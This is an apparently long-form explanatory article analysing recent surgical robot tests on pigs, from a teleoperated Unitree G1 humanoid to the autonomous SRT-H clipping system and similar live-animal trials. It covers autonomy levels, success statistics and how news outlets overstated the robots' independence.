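The pause counts are harder to interpret. Liang and colleagues say that redeploying the robot typically took at least three minutes and counted as a major pause. The first operation had eight deployments, which should mean about seven major pauses, since the initial deployment comes before the surgery starts, but they list only two. Some of the missing pauses may have lasted between one and three minutes, a range their categories don't cover. The second operation fits the definition, with four deployments and three major pauses. The rise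 from two major pauses to three is therefore probably misleading, and the second operation may well have had fewer interruptions overall.

The study reports console time, which leaves out the pauses, but not the time from first cut to last. UC San Diego says the recalibrations made both procedures take much longer than they would have with an existing surgical robot. Liang and colleagues describe the main steps as performed "rapidly", but this refers only to console time.

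Shanglei Liu, the senior author who teleoperated the robot, told UC San Diego that slowness is normal at this stage. He said the first robotic laparoscopic operation took six hours and the same operation now takes 30 minutes. A surgical robot can therefore succeed after a slow start, but the da Vinci's makers could redesign the whole machine around surgery, while a team using a general-purpose humanoid depends partly on what its manufacturer decides to build.

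### Bile, bleeding and a score of 2.5

The first operation had no major complications. In the second, a little bile spilled and the liver bed bled. The team dealt with both using suction and electrocautery, which seals blood vessels with heat.

The team had agreed in advance to switch to ordinary laparoscopic or open surgery in any of three situations:

- the pig's circulation became unstable
- the surgeon couldn't continue safely because of a poor view or too little room to work
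- the robot's technical limitations made it unsafe to finish

None of these happened. All three depend on a person's assessment, including the one about the robot.

Bile spills and liver bleeding are typical accidents when peeling the gallbladder off the liver with any method. The surgeon also worked faster in the second operation, which may have contributed.

Zekai Liang suggested a different cause to DoNews. The G1's arms are short, and the surgeon, who sees only the picture from inside the abdomen, can hardly tell when one is about to reach its limit. The instrument may then do something unexpected. Software could warn the surgeon, but Liang thinks the proper fix is a robot closer to adult size. The explanation is plausible, but it's one person's reconstruction after the event, and the study doesn't give a cause.

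Liang and colleagues also don't report any follow-up of the pigs after surgery, so their results wouldn't show a clip that slipped later or a slow bile leak.

Four of the people involved filled in a survey afterwards: one who had set up the system, two bedside assistants and the only console surgeon. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the system's overall clinical readiness at 2.5 on average. The person who had set it up rated its effectiveness at 4. The console surgeon rated the console 4 for intuitiveness but 3 for effectiveness, and the two assistants gave average ratings of 3 for effectiveness and 2.5 for readiness.

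An average of four scores from people who took part in the project is weak evidence and, if anything, is probably generous. The comments are more informative. Respondents found dissection smooth as long as the robot stayed within its limits, but its restricted movement and lack of strength required frequent repositioning and extra vigilance from the surgeon. They also mentioned intermittent overheating, and thought the interruptions would have to be fixed before anyone used the system on human patients.

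### The second robot

Accounts differ on how many robots took part in each operation. According to UC San Diego, one humanoid and a human assistant performed one operation, and two humanoids working side by side performed the other. Liang and colleagues write that a second humanoid held the camera and retracted tissue only "during a brief interval in the first case", and that a person gave most of the bedside assistance in both operations.

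The study is almost certainly right. Its authors were in the room, and they specify which operation it was and what the second robot did. Their other data also fit this account. They define minor pauses as brief adjustments by the bedside assistant and count four in the second operation, so somebody was assisting by hand. Someone also had to place the clips. The survey has categories for setup, bedside assistance and console operation, but none for operating an assistant robot.

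The published version contains the same account. In *US research team uses Unitree G1 humanoid robot to perform surgery*, a Global Times report based on the Nature article, Li (2026) wrote that the second robot was used briefly in the first operation. Perhaps the university's press office heard that the team had tried two arrangements, human with robot and robot with robot, and assumed there was one operation of each kind.

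Phelan (2026) still repeated the university's version in Gizmodo's *Humanoid Robots Just Performed Surgery Using Standard Medical Tools*, as did ABC News' *Humanoid robots make history, perform 2 surgeries in pigs for 1st time* (2026), which cited the university. The Next Web's *Humanoid robots just removed organs from live animals for the first time* even described the two operations as an escalation from one robot to two.

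It's less clear who controlled the second robot. UC San Diego calls both robots teleoperated. But the console had two hand controllers, one for each of the main robot's instruments, so the console surgeon couldn't have moved four robot arms at once. Either someone else steered the second robot, the surgeon switched between the two robots, or the team positioned the second one and left it still.

The number of operators is also uncertain. Shi (2026) wrote in the South China Morning Post article *US scientists use Chinese humanoid robot to carry out keyhole surgery* that two surgeons controlled the robot remotely. UC San Diego says Liu teleoperated it during the study and shows a photograph of another surgeon, Ryan Broderick, at the console during a gallbladder removal. Liang and colleagues report only one console surgeon for both operations. These accounts could all be roughly true if Liu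 or Broderick controlled the assistant robot. Liu might equally have operated the robot in earlier tests.

The disagreement has limited bearing on autonomy, because even in the university's version, people controlled both robots. It concerns how much of the manual work people did at the bedside, which was nearly all of it.

### What might count as a machine's decision

Calculating the joint angles involved no surgical choice, but some of the robot's other functions are harder to classify. The pivot constraint, for instance, restricted the surgeon in a sense, although it ruled out only movements that would strain the abdominal wall, which a laparoscopic surgeon has to avoid anyway. The da Vinci's linkage imposes the same restriction and is not considered autonomous.

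Filtering the pivot estimate involves slightly more discretion, because the software had to determine how much weight to give each new reading of the trocars' positions as the pig breathed. Liang and colleagues say only that they used a filter over time to prevent unsafe disturbances. A common type moves the estimate a fixed fraction of the way towards each new reading:

new estimate = old estimate + *f* × (reading − old estimate)

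If *f* is 0.1, a single false reading that is 10 mm off moves the estimate by only 1 mm. With 10 cm of a 30 cm shaft outside the body, the tip would then be off by about 3 mm instead of 30 mm. But the estimate also lags behind real movement. Choosing *f* is therefore a safety decision, but engineers make it before the operation. The filter affects the estimate of where the hole in the abdomen is, not what the surgeon does through it.

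Balance is the part of the robot's control most likely to have involved a learned policy. A standing humanoid has to keep adjusting its joints to stay upright, and many humanoids do so with policies trained by reinforcement learning. Liang and colleagues mention such policies in their review of recent progress in humanoids, but they don't describe how their own robot kept its balance. A learned policy may therefore have controlled the robot's stance throughout both operations. It would not have controlled the surgery, although a stumble could have harmed the pig.

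Software could in principle control when an operation pauses. The team paused when the pivot drifted a long way, the view deteriorated or an instrument behaved unexpectedly, and whenever the surgeon wanted to. The study doesn't mention whether the software raised an alarm in any of these cases, and it doesn't describe any automatic stop. People often had to stop because of two physical problems, overheating and drift.

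Zekai Liang's explanation of the bile and bleeding describes the hardest case to classify. If the arm reached its limit and the instrument then moved in a way the surgeon didn't expect, the robot was failing to follow the surgeon's commands, and neither a person nor software chose that path. Calling this autonomy would mean counting every malfunction as a decision. But it's hard to blame a surgeon for a movement he or she neither made nor could foresee.

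### No autonomy, on the original scale

Both operations belong at level 0 on the scale that Yang, Cambias and colleagues proposed. The pivot constraint is the best argument for level 1, because it restrains the surgeon, as a level 1 robot can. But it does not help the surgeon avoid particular tissue, as the software barrier in their level 1 example does. The humanoid's software would not have stopped the surgeon from pushing the forceps straight into the main bile duct.

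The same operations are at level 1 on the more common version, which Lee and colleagues use. That label doesn't mean that the humanoid helped decide anything.

Level 2 would require a surgeon to hand over a whole task to the robot, and the study doesn't describe this happening. The second humanoid comes closest, if the team did pose it and leave it holding the camera, but in that case it only kept the camera in place, as a stand would.

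Zekai Liang told DoNews that the project was partly a response to Elon Musk, who predicted in April 2025 that robots would surpass good surgeons within a few years and the best ones within about five. Liang disagrees with that timetable. He thinks autonomous surgery requires someone to settle who is liable, and a robot that can recognise anatomy and cope with the unexpected. The pig operations didn't test the robot for these abilities, because surgeons supplied them.

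### "Without Doctors Present"

Most news reports mentioned somewhere that people were in control, but their headlines and summaries often suggested otherwise. The most misleading headline was *Humanoid Robots Perform World-First Surgeries Without Doctors Present in Medical Breakthrough*, in the New York Sun (Curl, 2026), although according to the line under it, skilled surgeons remotely controlled the robots. Even "remotely" is an overstatement, as the console was beside the operating table according to The Next Web, and another doctor was standing over the pig.

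Other reports reversed the roles, presenting the robots as the surgeons and the humans as their helpers. *In groundbreaking first, humanoid robots performed surgery* (Paul, 2026), in Popular Science, carried the summary line "Don't worry; humans helped remotely." ABC News described one operation as led by a humanoid robot and assisted by a surgeon, though its picture captions say that surgeons guided the robots. Phelan wrote of a "robot surgeon" with a human assistant, and only later mentioned the robots' remote operators.

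The university's wording probably encouraged this. UC San Diego described a "human-robot team" consisting of a humanoid and a surgeon acting as its assistant. That describes who stood at the bedside accurately but omits the person operating from the console. In the same release, senior author Michael Yip mentions the potential of "remotely operated and autonomous humanoid robots" together, although the study tested only the remotely operated kind.

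Some outlets were clear from the start that humans controlled the robots. The Next Web wrote in its opening summary that "a human drove every move". It also wrote, wrongly, that the team had taught the robot to hold a scalpel. The robot held forceps, and the team built mounts and control software instead of training it. The Chinese business outlet 第一财经 (Yicai) headlined its report *人形机器人给猪做了手术，但“主刀者”还是人类医生* (2026), which translates roughly as "Humanoid robots operated on pigs, but the lead surgeon was still a human doctor". The American College of Surgeons, the professional body for US surgeons, used the word "teleoperated" in its headline, *Fellows Participate in First Teleoperated Humanoid Robot Surgery* (2026).

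Few outside experts have commented publicly. Chen Jing, vice president of a Chinese institute for technology and strategy, told Li that the study was a landmark because it opened a way to replace specialised surgical machines with general-purpose ones. But he expected humanoids to take at least five to ten years to enter the operating room. He thought they were more likely, in the short term, to hold cameras and retract tissue than to act as independent lead surgeons. ICT&health's *Two humanoid robots performed laparoscopic surgery* reached a similar conclusion about the robots' most realistic role.

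Unitree's spokesperson confirmed the robot's model to Li and said that if the surgery was real, the robot was at least precise enough to operate on pigs.

第一财经 also quoted an unnamed senior neurosurgeon as saying that even mature systems such as the da Vinci offer only remote control and that "self-driving" surgery is still far off. The neurosurgeon was speaking before this study, but the remark still accurately describes the San Diego operations. It gives little indication of how quickly other laboratories are automating individual surgical steps.

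## How a 2025 system clipped and cut without a surgeon's control

The San Diego team withdrew one of the humanoid's arms and placed the clips by hand. A year before they published, another group reported automating the same step. *SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that clipped and cut the cystic duct and artery on organs from dead pigs, with nobody steering the instruments. The group came from Johns Hopkins University, Stanford University and Optosurgical, a surgical technology company, and published the study in Science Robotics in July 2025.

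SRT-H is short for Hierarchical Surgical Robot Transformer. A transformer is the type of neural network behind most language models, and the system is hierarchical because one policy gives instructions to another. Both policies learned by imitating thousands of demonstrations that people recorded at a console. The robot was a dVRK Si, which has three instrument arms and a camera arm.

### From images to a movement

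The high-level policy decides what the robot should do next. It runs every three seconds, according to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a technical summary from DeepLearning.AI. Each time, it takes in the five latest images from the endoscope, the camera that films the operating area, and produces three outputs:

- a task instruction, such as "clip third clip right tube"
- a corrective instruction, such as "move the right gripper away from me"
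- a correction flag, which is either true or false

The low-level policy receives the correction instruction if the flag is true and the task instruction if it is false.

The low-level policy combines this instruction with images from the endoscope and from two small wrist cameras on the instruments, which help with depth. It outputs about two seconds of movement for both arms, specifying how far each instrument tip should travel, how it should turn and how wide its jaws should open. The robot carries out only the beginning of this plan, about 30 time steps for grasping and 20 for clipping or cutting, and then the policy runs again on new images. If the robot runs at 30 steps per second, the rate at which the team recorded its demonstrations, that is about one second of movement for grasping and two thirds of a second for clipping or cutting.

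The policy specifies movements relative to the instrument's current position, such as "3 mm to the left", rather than a fixed point to move to. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (Zbinden, Nelson and colleagues, 2025), a study of how to test surgical policies in simulation, notes that this kind of output helps with inaccurate hardware. A policy that sees both the instrument's tip and the target can close the gap between them in small steps, much as a surgeon does, so the robot needs less absolute accuracy than one that moves to calculated coordinates.

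Unlike the humanoid's movements, SRT-H's depend on how the tissue looks.

### Seventeen tasks

*ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which describes the training recordings, breaks the clipping and cutting step into 17 tasks. In the first, the left instrument grasps the neck of the gallbladder and pulls it to spread the tubes apart. The right instrument then puts a clip at the bottom of the left tube and returns to its home position, where a person loads another clip. It places a second clip close to the first and a third at the top of the tube, returning home after each. Scissors cut the tube between the clips and return home. The robot then repeats the eight clipping, cutting and return tasks on the right tube.

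The 17 tasks are one grasp, six clips, two cuts and eight returns. The returns are probably easy, since the instrument only has to back away to a fixed position, so "17 tasks" makes the step sound harder than it is. The other nine tasks involve handling tissue. *SutureBot* (2025), a paper on autonomous stitching that shares authors with SRT-H, describes the SRT-H tasks as requiring notably less dexterity than suturing.

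The instructions identify the tubes by their position in the picture, as "left tube" and "right tube". The left tube is typically the cystic duct and the right one the artery. SRT-H doesn't have to work out which tube carries bile, or whether either is the main bile duct. Someone has already made sure that exactly two tubes are in view and that both should be cut.

The high-level policy has to work out how much of the step is done. Five recent images can't cover the whole step, so it presumably relies on what they show, such as how many clips are already on each tube and whether the right arm is holding scissors or a clip applier.

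### One clip and a missed grasp

Just after the robot starts, its left forceps might reach for the neck of the gallbladder and close without grasping it. The endoscope images would then show the closed forceps with the gallbladder lying slack behind them.

1. The high-level policy sets the flag to true and puts out a correction, such as "move the left gripper closer to me".
2. The low-level policy receives this correction without the task instruction, and moves the left arm accordingly.
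3. At its next run, the high-level policy takes in new images. If the forceps are now well placed, it sets the flag back to false, and the instruction is again to grasp the gallbladder.
4. The low-level policy closes the forceps on the neck and pulls.
5. The next instruction is to put the first clip on the left tube. The left arm keeps pulling while the right arm brings up the clip applier, until its open jaws are on either side of the tube.
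6. The jaws close and open again. Zbinden and colleagues count the task as a success only if the clip then stays on the tube.
7. The high-level policy puts out the instruction to go back, and the robot waits at the home position for a new clip.

The project page for *SRT-H* (2025) has videos of three such recoveries. In one, the forceps miss the gallbladder, and in another, the clip applier overshoots the tube. In the third, the applier's jaws move toward both tubes at once, and a correction redirects them to one. This error is more alarming because a clip around both the duct and the artery might not close either properly.

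The corrections are 18 kinds of simple movement, according to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*. The policy learned them from demonstrations in which a person deliberately started with an instrument in the wrong place and then corrected its position. Axel Krieger, who led the work at Johns Hopkins, said in Science Friday's *A Robot Performed Surgery All By Itself* (2025) that the team had to predict how the robot might fail and add those mistakes to the training data.

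SRT-H can therefore recover from anticipated mistakes that moving an instrument can correct. These include many mistakes in placing a clip, but it can't repair a torn duct or undo a cut. Scissors can also close in much less than three seconds, so they may cut in the wrong place before the high-level policy runs again. The low-level policy runs more often, but it follows the last instruction it received.

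### Eight gallbladders

The test used eight pig gallbladders that weren't in the training data. SRT-H completed all 17 tasks on each, and nobody had to take over. Krieger told Science Friday that the team hadn't expected to get that far without intervening.

The robot made and corrected an average of about six mistakes per gallbladder, according to ZME Science. The team recorded recovery demonstrations only for the nine tasks that involved tissue (grasping, clipping and cutting), so the corrections probably all came during those tasks. As many as two thirds of the nine may have gone off course before they succeeded.

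The team also tested the system on tissue stained with red dye to imitate blood, which it hadn't seen in training, and the project page reports that it still performed well. This is useful evidence that the policy doesn't depend on the exact colours of a clean organ, but weak evidence that it can handle bleeding, because dye doesn't flow from a cut, hide the bleeding vessel or need to be stopped.

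Krieger said the comparison with human performance was small and involved a single surgeon. The robot was slower than the surgeon, but it moved more smoothly and its instruments took shorter paths. According to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, the team modified the instruments for this comparison to make the motions of clipping and cutting without clipping or cutting anything, so the surgeon and the robot could work on the same organs.

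The team ran the robot slowly to let someone step in, so its speed is a poor measure of what the method could do. Krieger called the result an early indication that the robot was getting "on par with even an expert surgeon". That seems too generous, because smoothness and path length measure how tidily an instrument moves, and surgeons vary a lot in both. The comparison couldn't measure whether clips held, since the instruments didn't place any.

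### Removing parts of the system

Kim and colleagues also ran ablations, which are tests with one part of a system removed to find out how much it contributes. There were four:

- In the "task only" version, the high-level policy named tasks but never corrections.
- Another version had no wrist cameras, so both policies worked from the endoscope alone.
- A third skipped a later round of training for the high-level policy. In this kind of training, a person watches the system run and supplies the right instruction when it puts out a wrong one, and the policy then learns from those cases.
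- The "end-to-end" version had no hierarchy, so a single policy went straight from images to movements.

Kim and colleagues compared these versions on success, duration and recovery from bad positions. They concluded that the hierarchy makes the robot better at recovering. This fits the design, since a single policy has no separate step for detecting a failed grasp.

Zbinden and colleagues reprint the results of the version without wrist cameras, because their simulator shows only the endoscope's view. That version succeeded in all three attempts at the first clip, two of three at the third clip and two of three at cutting the duct, or seven of nine overall.

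ZME Science points out that the wrist cameras are too bulky to go through a trocar, so the ablation that removed them tested the version closest to one that could operate inside an abdomen. Krieger told Science Friday that the robot can do the procedure through small openings, which is true of the da Vinci, but not with these cameras attached.

A robot has to place six clips and make two cuts in each operation. If it succeeded at each of these eight tasks 78% of the time, or seven times out of nine, it would complete all of them in only about 13% of operations. Nine attempts are too few to make this estimate reliable, because the true success rate per task could be anywhere between about 40% and 97%. For the same reason, these results can't establish how much the wrist cameras help.

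### Why recovery matters

A robot that has to complete many tasks in a row needs to be very reliable at each one. Suppose every task succeeds 99% of the time and any failure ruins the operation. The chance of completing all 17 is:

0.99¹⁷ ≈ 0.84

About one operation in six would fail. To complete 99% of operations, the robot could fail at only about one task in 1,700.

The calculation assumes that the tasks are independent, which isn't quite right. An organ with thin or awkwardly placed tubes would make every clip harder, so failures would tend to cluster in the same operations. But a longer procedure still has more chances for something to go wrong, and the project page gives this as a main reason for the design.

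Engineers can deal with this by trying to make every first attempt succeed, or by letting attempts fail and making sure the robot recovers. SRT-H relies heavily on recovery. If two thirds of the tasks that involve tissue need a correction, those corrections have to work about 98.5% of the time for 99% of the tasks to succeed. That's demanding, but probably easier than getting a clip applier around a soft, moving tube on the first try 99 times in 100.

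### What eight out of eight establishes

A 100% success rate in eight trials doesn't mean that the true success rate is 100%. The usual way to express the uncertainty is a 95% confidence interval. For eight successes in eight trials, its lower end is the success rate *p* at which a perfect run would happen only 2.5% of the time:

*p*⁸ = 0.025, so *p* ≈ 0.63

The results therefore can't rule out a true success rate of 63%, which would mean failing on more than one gallbladder in three, although the team would have been lucky to get these results at that rate. Over 17 tasks, a 63% success rate corresponds to about 97.3% success per task. Even a robot with 99% success per task would complete eight gallbladders in a row only about a quarter of the time.

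More trials would narrow the range quickly at first and then very slowly. Raising the lower end to 99% would take 367 successes in a row. In the Medicare analysis of laparoscopic operations, surgeons injured the main bile duct in 0.23% of operations. Showing with the same confidence that a robot failed less often than that would take about 1,600 operations without a failure.

Eight successes out of eight is a strong result for a system of this kind, and it shows that a learned policy can complete the whole step repeatedly. It does not measure safety, which would be unreasonable to demand of a first demonstration. The confidence interval applies only to organs like the eight in the test, prepared in the same way.

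### What people still did

Each gallbladder arrived attached to the liver and covered by tissue. To prepare it, a person dissected the hepatocystic triangle with forceps until the critical view of safety was clear.

Hansen and colleagues describe further preparations for the training recordings. The tests presumably used the same preparations, because a policy trained by imitation works best on scenes that resemble its training images.

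- The team excluded about 10% of the organs because of unusual anatomy, such as an artery that branched or crossed the duct.
- A clamp on the end of the cystic duct kept bile from flowing out.
- The third instrument arm held the organ almost upright and didn't move, and a rack underneath supported the tissue so that it wouldn't tear.
- The camera stayed in one position, which the team had chosen beforehand.
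- An open frame stood in for the abdominal wall and marked where the instruments would enter a patient. It left room to reach in and change them.

The exclusions are the most important of these. Unusual anatomy is one reason gallbladder removal can be dangerous, and a surgeon has to work with whatever anatomy the patient has. Excluding such organs is reasonable when the aim is to find out whether a robot can learn the step at all. But it means that a person had already solved the hardest problem, recognising the anatomy, before SRT-H started.

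During the step, people also loaded the clips and swapped the clip applier for scissors and back. In the order of tasks that Hansen and colleagues give, someone has to load a clip four times and change the right-hand tool three times between the first grasp and the last cut. The robot paused automatically for this. It couldn't have finished without this help, though a nurse or assistant would do the same jobs for a human surgeon. "Without human intervention" is a fair description of how SRT-H operated if it means that nobody steered the robot or corrected its choices.

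A person could also have stopped the system. Krieger describes the surgeon as a supervisor who can take over at any time, and according to ZME Science, people can override the system by voice or touchscreen. Because the high-level policy gives its instructions in plain English, a supervisor can read what the robot is about to attempt. That is an advantage over a policy that outputs only joint movements, although three seconds isn't long to read an instruction, compare it with the picture, and object to it.

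### What the organs could not do

In this test, the liver sat still on a rack. In a living pig, the diaphragm moves the liver and gallbladder with every breath, so a tube between the clip applier's jaws may move before they close. SRT-H takes in new images often enough that it might cope with slow movement, but the test couldn't show whether it does.

The organs also had no circulation, so the cystic artery would not have bled if the scissors had nicked it before the clips were on. In a live animal, blood could have covered the view within seconds. The clamp ruled out most bile spills. ZME Science also mentions fogged lenses as a problem and quotes the team as acknowledging that moving to live animals "brings several challenges". Krieger told Science Friday that live pigs were the next step.

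SRT-H did not attempt the dissection before the clips or the separation of the gallbladder from the liver after them. Both are harder to divide into short, repeatable tasks because, while a clip is either on the tube or not, each stroke of a dissection depends on what the last one uncovered.

### Step or operation, level 2 or level 4

Kim and colleagues accurately claim "step-level autonomy" in their abstract. ZME Science wrote that the robot had removed gallbladders in eight separate procedures, but the gallbladders were still attached to the livers when it finished. The site also quoted Krieger as telling the Guardian that "what we've done here is really a full procedure". He was more careful with Science Friday, where he divided gallbladder surgery into three large parts and said the robot had done one of them.

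ZME Science also places SRT-H at level 4, where a robot makes medical decisions under a doctor's supervision. SRT-H fit much of that description within the clipping and cutting step. It decided when a task was finished, which came next, whether something had gone wrong, how to fix it, and where on the tube to place each clip.

But people had fixed the larger plan in advance, including the number of clips and the order of the tubes. The high-level policy also had no output meaning "the anatomy is unclear, so don't clip", so the system was not making many medical decisions. According to ZME Science, the team was considering adding uncertainty estimates to flag when the system might be confused, which implies that it had none in this test.

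Level 2 fits SRT-H better, because a person prepared the scene and started the robot, which then carried out the work. The procedure was unusually long and flexible for level 2. The scale's own example is a row of stitches along a line the surgeon has marked, and SRT-H had no marks to follow. Getting from one task to 17 in sequence, with recovery from mistakes, is a bigger advance than a reader would guess from the level alone.

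### The same operation, divided the other way

SRT-H and the San Diego humanoid handled almost exactly opposite parts of a gallbladder removal.

| Stage | Humanoid operations on live pigs | SRT-H on pig organs |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Mostly moved by an assistant | Fixed in place by the team |
| Holding tissue out of the way | Mostly done by an assistant | Third arm posed by the team; SRT-H pulled on the gallbladder's neck |
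| Dissecting the hepatocystic triangle | Surgeon, through the humanoid | A person, beforehand |
| Judging the critical view of safety | Surgeon | A person, beforehand |
| Clipping and cutting the duct and artery | Surgical team, by hand | SRT-H |
| Loading clips | Surgical team | A person |
| Dealing with bile and bleeding | Surgical team | Did not arise |
| Freeing the gallbladder from the liver | Surgeon, through the humanoid | Not attempted |

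SRT-H decided its own movements during clipping and cutting, the one stage that the humanoid team did by hand. A surgeon at a console controlled the humanoid in the stages that SRT-H never attempted.

In the pig operations, clipping, the stage that SRT-H performed, took between 7% and 10% of the time that the San Diego team recorded for the four stages. Freeing the gallbladder from the liver took more than half. Automating clipping would save a surgeon little time, though a mistake at that stage can injure a patient for life.

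Combining the two systems wouldn't produce an autonomous gallbladder removal, because in San Diego and at Johns Hopkins, a person looked at the dissected triangle and decided it was safe to clip.

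## Autonomous surgical steps tried in live pigs

Krieger said that live pigs were the next step for SRT-H, but nobody seems to have published that test. Zbinden and colleagues reran a version of the policy in a simulator and on nine pieces of excised pig tissue. In September 2026, Yee, Oh and colleagues still listed SRT-H among the ex vivo results, meaning tests on organs removed from the body, in *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*. Their own policy removed the appendix in three of four live rabbits, with a surgeon choosing each phase.

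A few other teams have let software carry out surgical tasks in live animals. Most of the tasks were short, and most tests involved very few animals.

### What a living body adds

In a live pig, the gallbladder moves with every breath. Suppose the cystic duct travels 10 mm back and forth 14 times a minute. SRT-H moves a clip applier for about two thirds of a second before taking in new images. In that time the duct could shift by almost 5 mm, which might be enough to leave the clip half on the duct.

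Organs also shift in slower and less predictable ways. The bowel contracts by itself, gas pressure in the abdomen varies, and pulling on one organ moves the organs around it. As a result, a correct plan may target the wrong tissue a minute later.

When tissue bleeds, the policy has to do something different while working from images unlike most of its training data. Electrocautery also makes smoke, which a test without current doesn't produce. In a closed abdomen, the smoke stays in front of the camera until someone vents it.

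Mistakes also have worse consequences in live pigs. A team can replace a torn organ on a rack, but a torn duct in a live pig may end the experiment, and a badly closed duct may leak days later. Supervisors therefore have good reason to step in early, which protects the animal but prevents them from finding out what the robot would have done next.

Ex vivo tests are still better for some purposes, mainly because a team can run more of them. A single live animal can show that a step is possible, but it provides almost no information about how often the step would work. SRT-H succeeded on all eight organs, which puts the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for its success rate at 63%. By the same calculation, the lower end is 2.5% for one success in one pig and 40% for four in four.

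### STAR and the bowel

Krieger was also a senior author of *Autonomous Robotic Laparoscopic Surgery for Intestinal Anastomosis* (Saeidi, Opfermann and colleagues, 2022), which describes what is probably still the best-documented live test of autonomous surgery on soft tissue. The Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR) sewed together two ends of small bowel in four live pigs, using one industrial-type arm with a motorised suturing tool and another with a special camera.

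People first hung the bowel in place with threads through the abdominal wall and put markers on its corners that a near-infrared camera could detect through blood. The software then waited for a pause in the pig's breathing, built a 3D model of the tissue and generated two plans, one with evenly spaced stitches and one with extra stitches at the corners. An operator chose a plan and the robot sewed, stopping after each stitch for an assistant to clear loose thread. If the tissue had moved by more than 3 mm since the plan was made, the software prompted the operator to approve a new one.

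STAR completed more than 83% of the suturing without adjustment. The group's earlier system, which sewed bowel held still outside the body, completed 57.8% without adjustment. When STAR missed a stitch, the operator corrected its position slightly and had it try again. STAR fits level 3 on the original scale because the software proposed plans and a person picked one.

The engineers explicitly programmed the planning and stitching. The main learned part was a neural network that detected whether the tissue was moving with the pig's breathing. The team trained it on 9,294 labelled examples they had recorded during bowel operations on live pigs.

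Tests of this network allow a rare direct comparison between bench and animal results. It was right 91.5% of the time on artificial bowel and 90% on images from the four pigs. The accuracy of a simpler method, which applied a threshold to how much the picture changed, fell from 76% to 58%. Bench accuracy can therefore carry over to animals almost perfectly or quite badly, depending on the method. Learning from live animals probably helped the network.

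Yee and colleagues similarly found in rabbits that training on dead animals added almost nothing once the policy had enough recordings from live ones. Their software for recognising the phase of the operation matched the surgeon's assessment only 24.6% of the time with the endoscope they used on the day, so the surgeon had to choose the phase.

Saeidi and colleagues kept their pigs for a week to see how the bowel healed, and compared the results with a surgeon's hand sewing. They also ran a larger comparison on artificial bowel, because some measures of a good seam can't be taken after a week of healing. Four animals is a small sample, and about one stitch in six may have needed a person. But it's clear what the robot did, what people did and how the team counted, unlike in most of the later tests.

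### Three tasks in Hong Kong

In a Hong Kong study published in the same issue of Science Robotics as SRT-H, software held tissue out of the way, picked up gauze and clipped a blood vessel in a live pig, according to the Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK, 2025). All three are jobs for an assistant, and the university describes the robot as a potential third hand for the surgeon.

The team used reinforcement learning, not recordings of surgeons, to train a policy in SurRoL, a surgical simulator that CUHK developed with Johns Hopkins. The policy then controlled a real robot without further training, which engineers call zero-shot transfer. This often fails because simulated tissue doesn't look or behave much like real tissue.

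The Hong Kong system gets around part of this problem by separating seeing from moving. CUHK's *Embodied Intelligence Platform for Surgical Robot Automation* lists four components, which would work roughly as follows when the robot picks up a piece of gauze:

1. Visual parsing finds the gauze and the instrument in the endoscope's two images and estimates how far away they are.
2. A "perceptual regressor" converts this into the kind of description the policy had in the simulator, such as the positions of the gauze and the gripper.
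3. The policy uses these values to choose the next movement.
4. A visual servoing controller, which is conventional control software, keeps comparing the instrument with its target in the images and corrects the movement.

The policy therefore doesn't need to be trained on pigs. If the first two components deliver the right positions, its task is much the same as in the simulator. Yee and colleagues' policy worked directly from images, which may explain why they needed live training data and this system didn't.

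Much then depends on the estimate of depth. In a standard stereo camera, a point appears in slightly different places in the left and right images, and the difference gives its distance:

depth = *f* × *B* / *d*

Here *f* is the focal length in pixels, *B* is the distance between the lenses and *d* is the difference in pixels. For a small endoscope with *f* = 1,000 and *B* = 5 mm, a difference of 50 pixels means the point is 100 mm away. If the software is wrong by one pixel, the depth is wrong by about 2 mm at that distance and about 8 mm at 200 mm. Such errors are a good reason to have a fourth component that keeps correcting the movement as the instrument gets closer.

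A policy that receives only positions can't react to anything those positions don't capture. Unless its input also represents bleeding, for example, the policy will continue even if the animal bleeds.

The robot was Cornerstone Robotics' Sentire surgical system. MedTech Spectrum's *Cornerstone Robotics Completes World's First Clinical Validation of Autonomous Surgery* adds that the team first tested the system on excised pig stomach, that the live pig weighed about 30 kg, and that the robot ran in a "supervised autonomy" mode. Presumably a surgeon decided when each task started, which would make this level 2. Yee and colleagues note that the tasks didn't involve electric current, so the software didn't have to handle smoke from its own cutting.

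The three tasks also differ a lot in how much harm a mistake could do. A robot that misses a piece of gauze can try again, but pulling too hard on tissue can tear it, and a badly placed clip can leave a vessel bleeding. Success at all three in one animal is an advance over systems built for a single task, though only the clipping comes close to the most consequential step of a gallbladder removal.

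The study is peer-reviewed and better documented than most, but neither the university's release nor the company's account gives the number of attempts in the pig, the success rate or how often the supervisor stepped in. "Successfully performed" could mean one attempt at each task or twenty. Yip Hon-chi, the surgeon who led the animal testing, told CUHK that the system stayed stable despite differences in tissue and lighting. One pig provides little variety, so most of the evidence for that stability presumably comes from the excised tissue.

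Some of the people involved also have a commercial interest. According to MedTech Spectrum, the study's corresponding author, Jerry Wang, is a co-founder of Cornerstone Robotics. Samuel Au, whom CUHK describes as a professor and co-director of the centre that hosted the experiments, is the company's founder and chief executive. Such ties are common in surgical robotics and don't make the results wrong, but they may help explain why the headline called a test on one pig a "clinical validation", a term normally used for tests on patients.

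### Toumai and the 88%

On 24 December 2025, Shanghai MicroPort MedBot used an AI model called Neuron to control its Toumai surgical robot in an operation on a 30 kg pig. The company announced the test two weeks later. According to The Daily Tribune's *Chinese Robot Makes History by Completing Autonomous Surgery Without Human Intervention*, the robot clamped and cut the bile duct, among other steps. It did 88% of the procedure correctly on the first attempt, then corrected the rest, the article says.

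This is the closest live-animal test so far to SRT-H, and the two systems seem to have a similar structure. A text credited to MedBot in Shanghai Jiao Tong University's medical robotics newsletter (2026) describes a model with one layer for decisions and another for execution. If this is accurate, the software chose its own next action within the step, as SRT-H did.

The meaning of the 88% figure has changed between reports. In The Daily Tribune it's a share of the procedure, and in Firstpost's *China's AI robot pulls off complex surgery on pig* (2026) it's a share of the steps. The Chinese text gives it as the success rate of "local operation steps" (局部操作步骤) in the first trial, and adds that the robot adjusted as it went and finished the whole operation in one go. The most natural reading is that the team divided the work into small actions and 88% of them succeeded without a correction.

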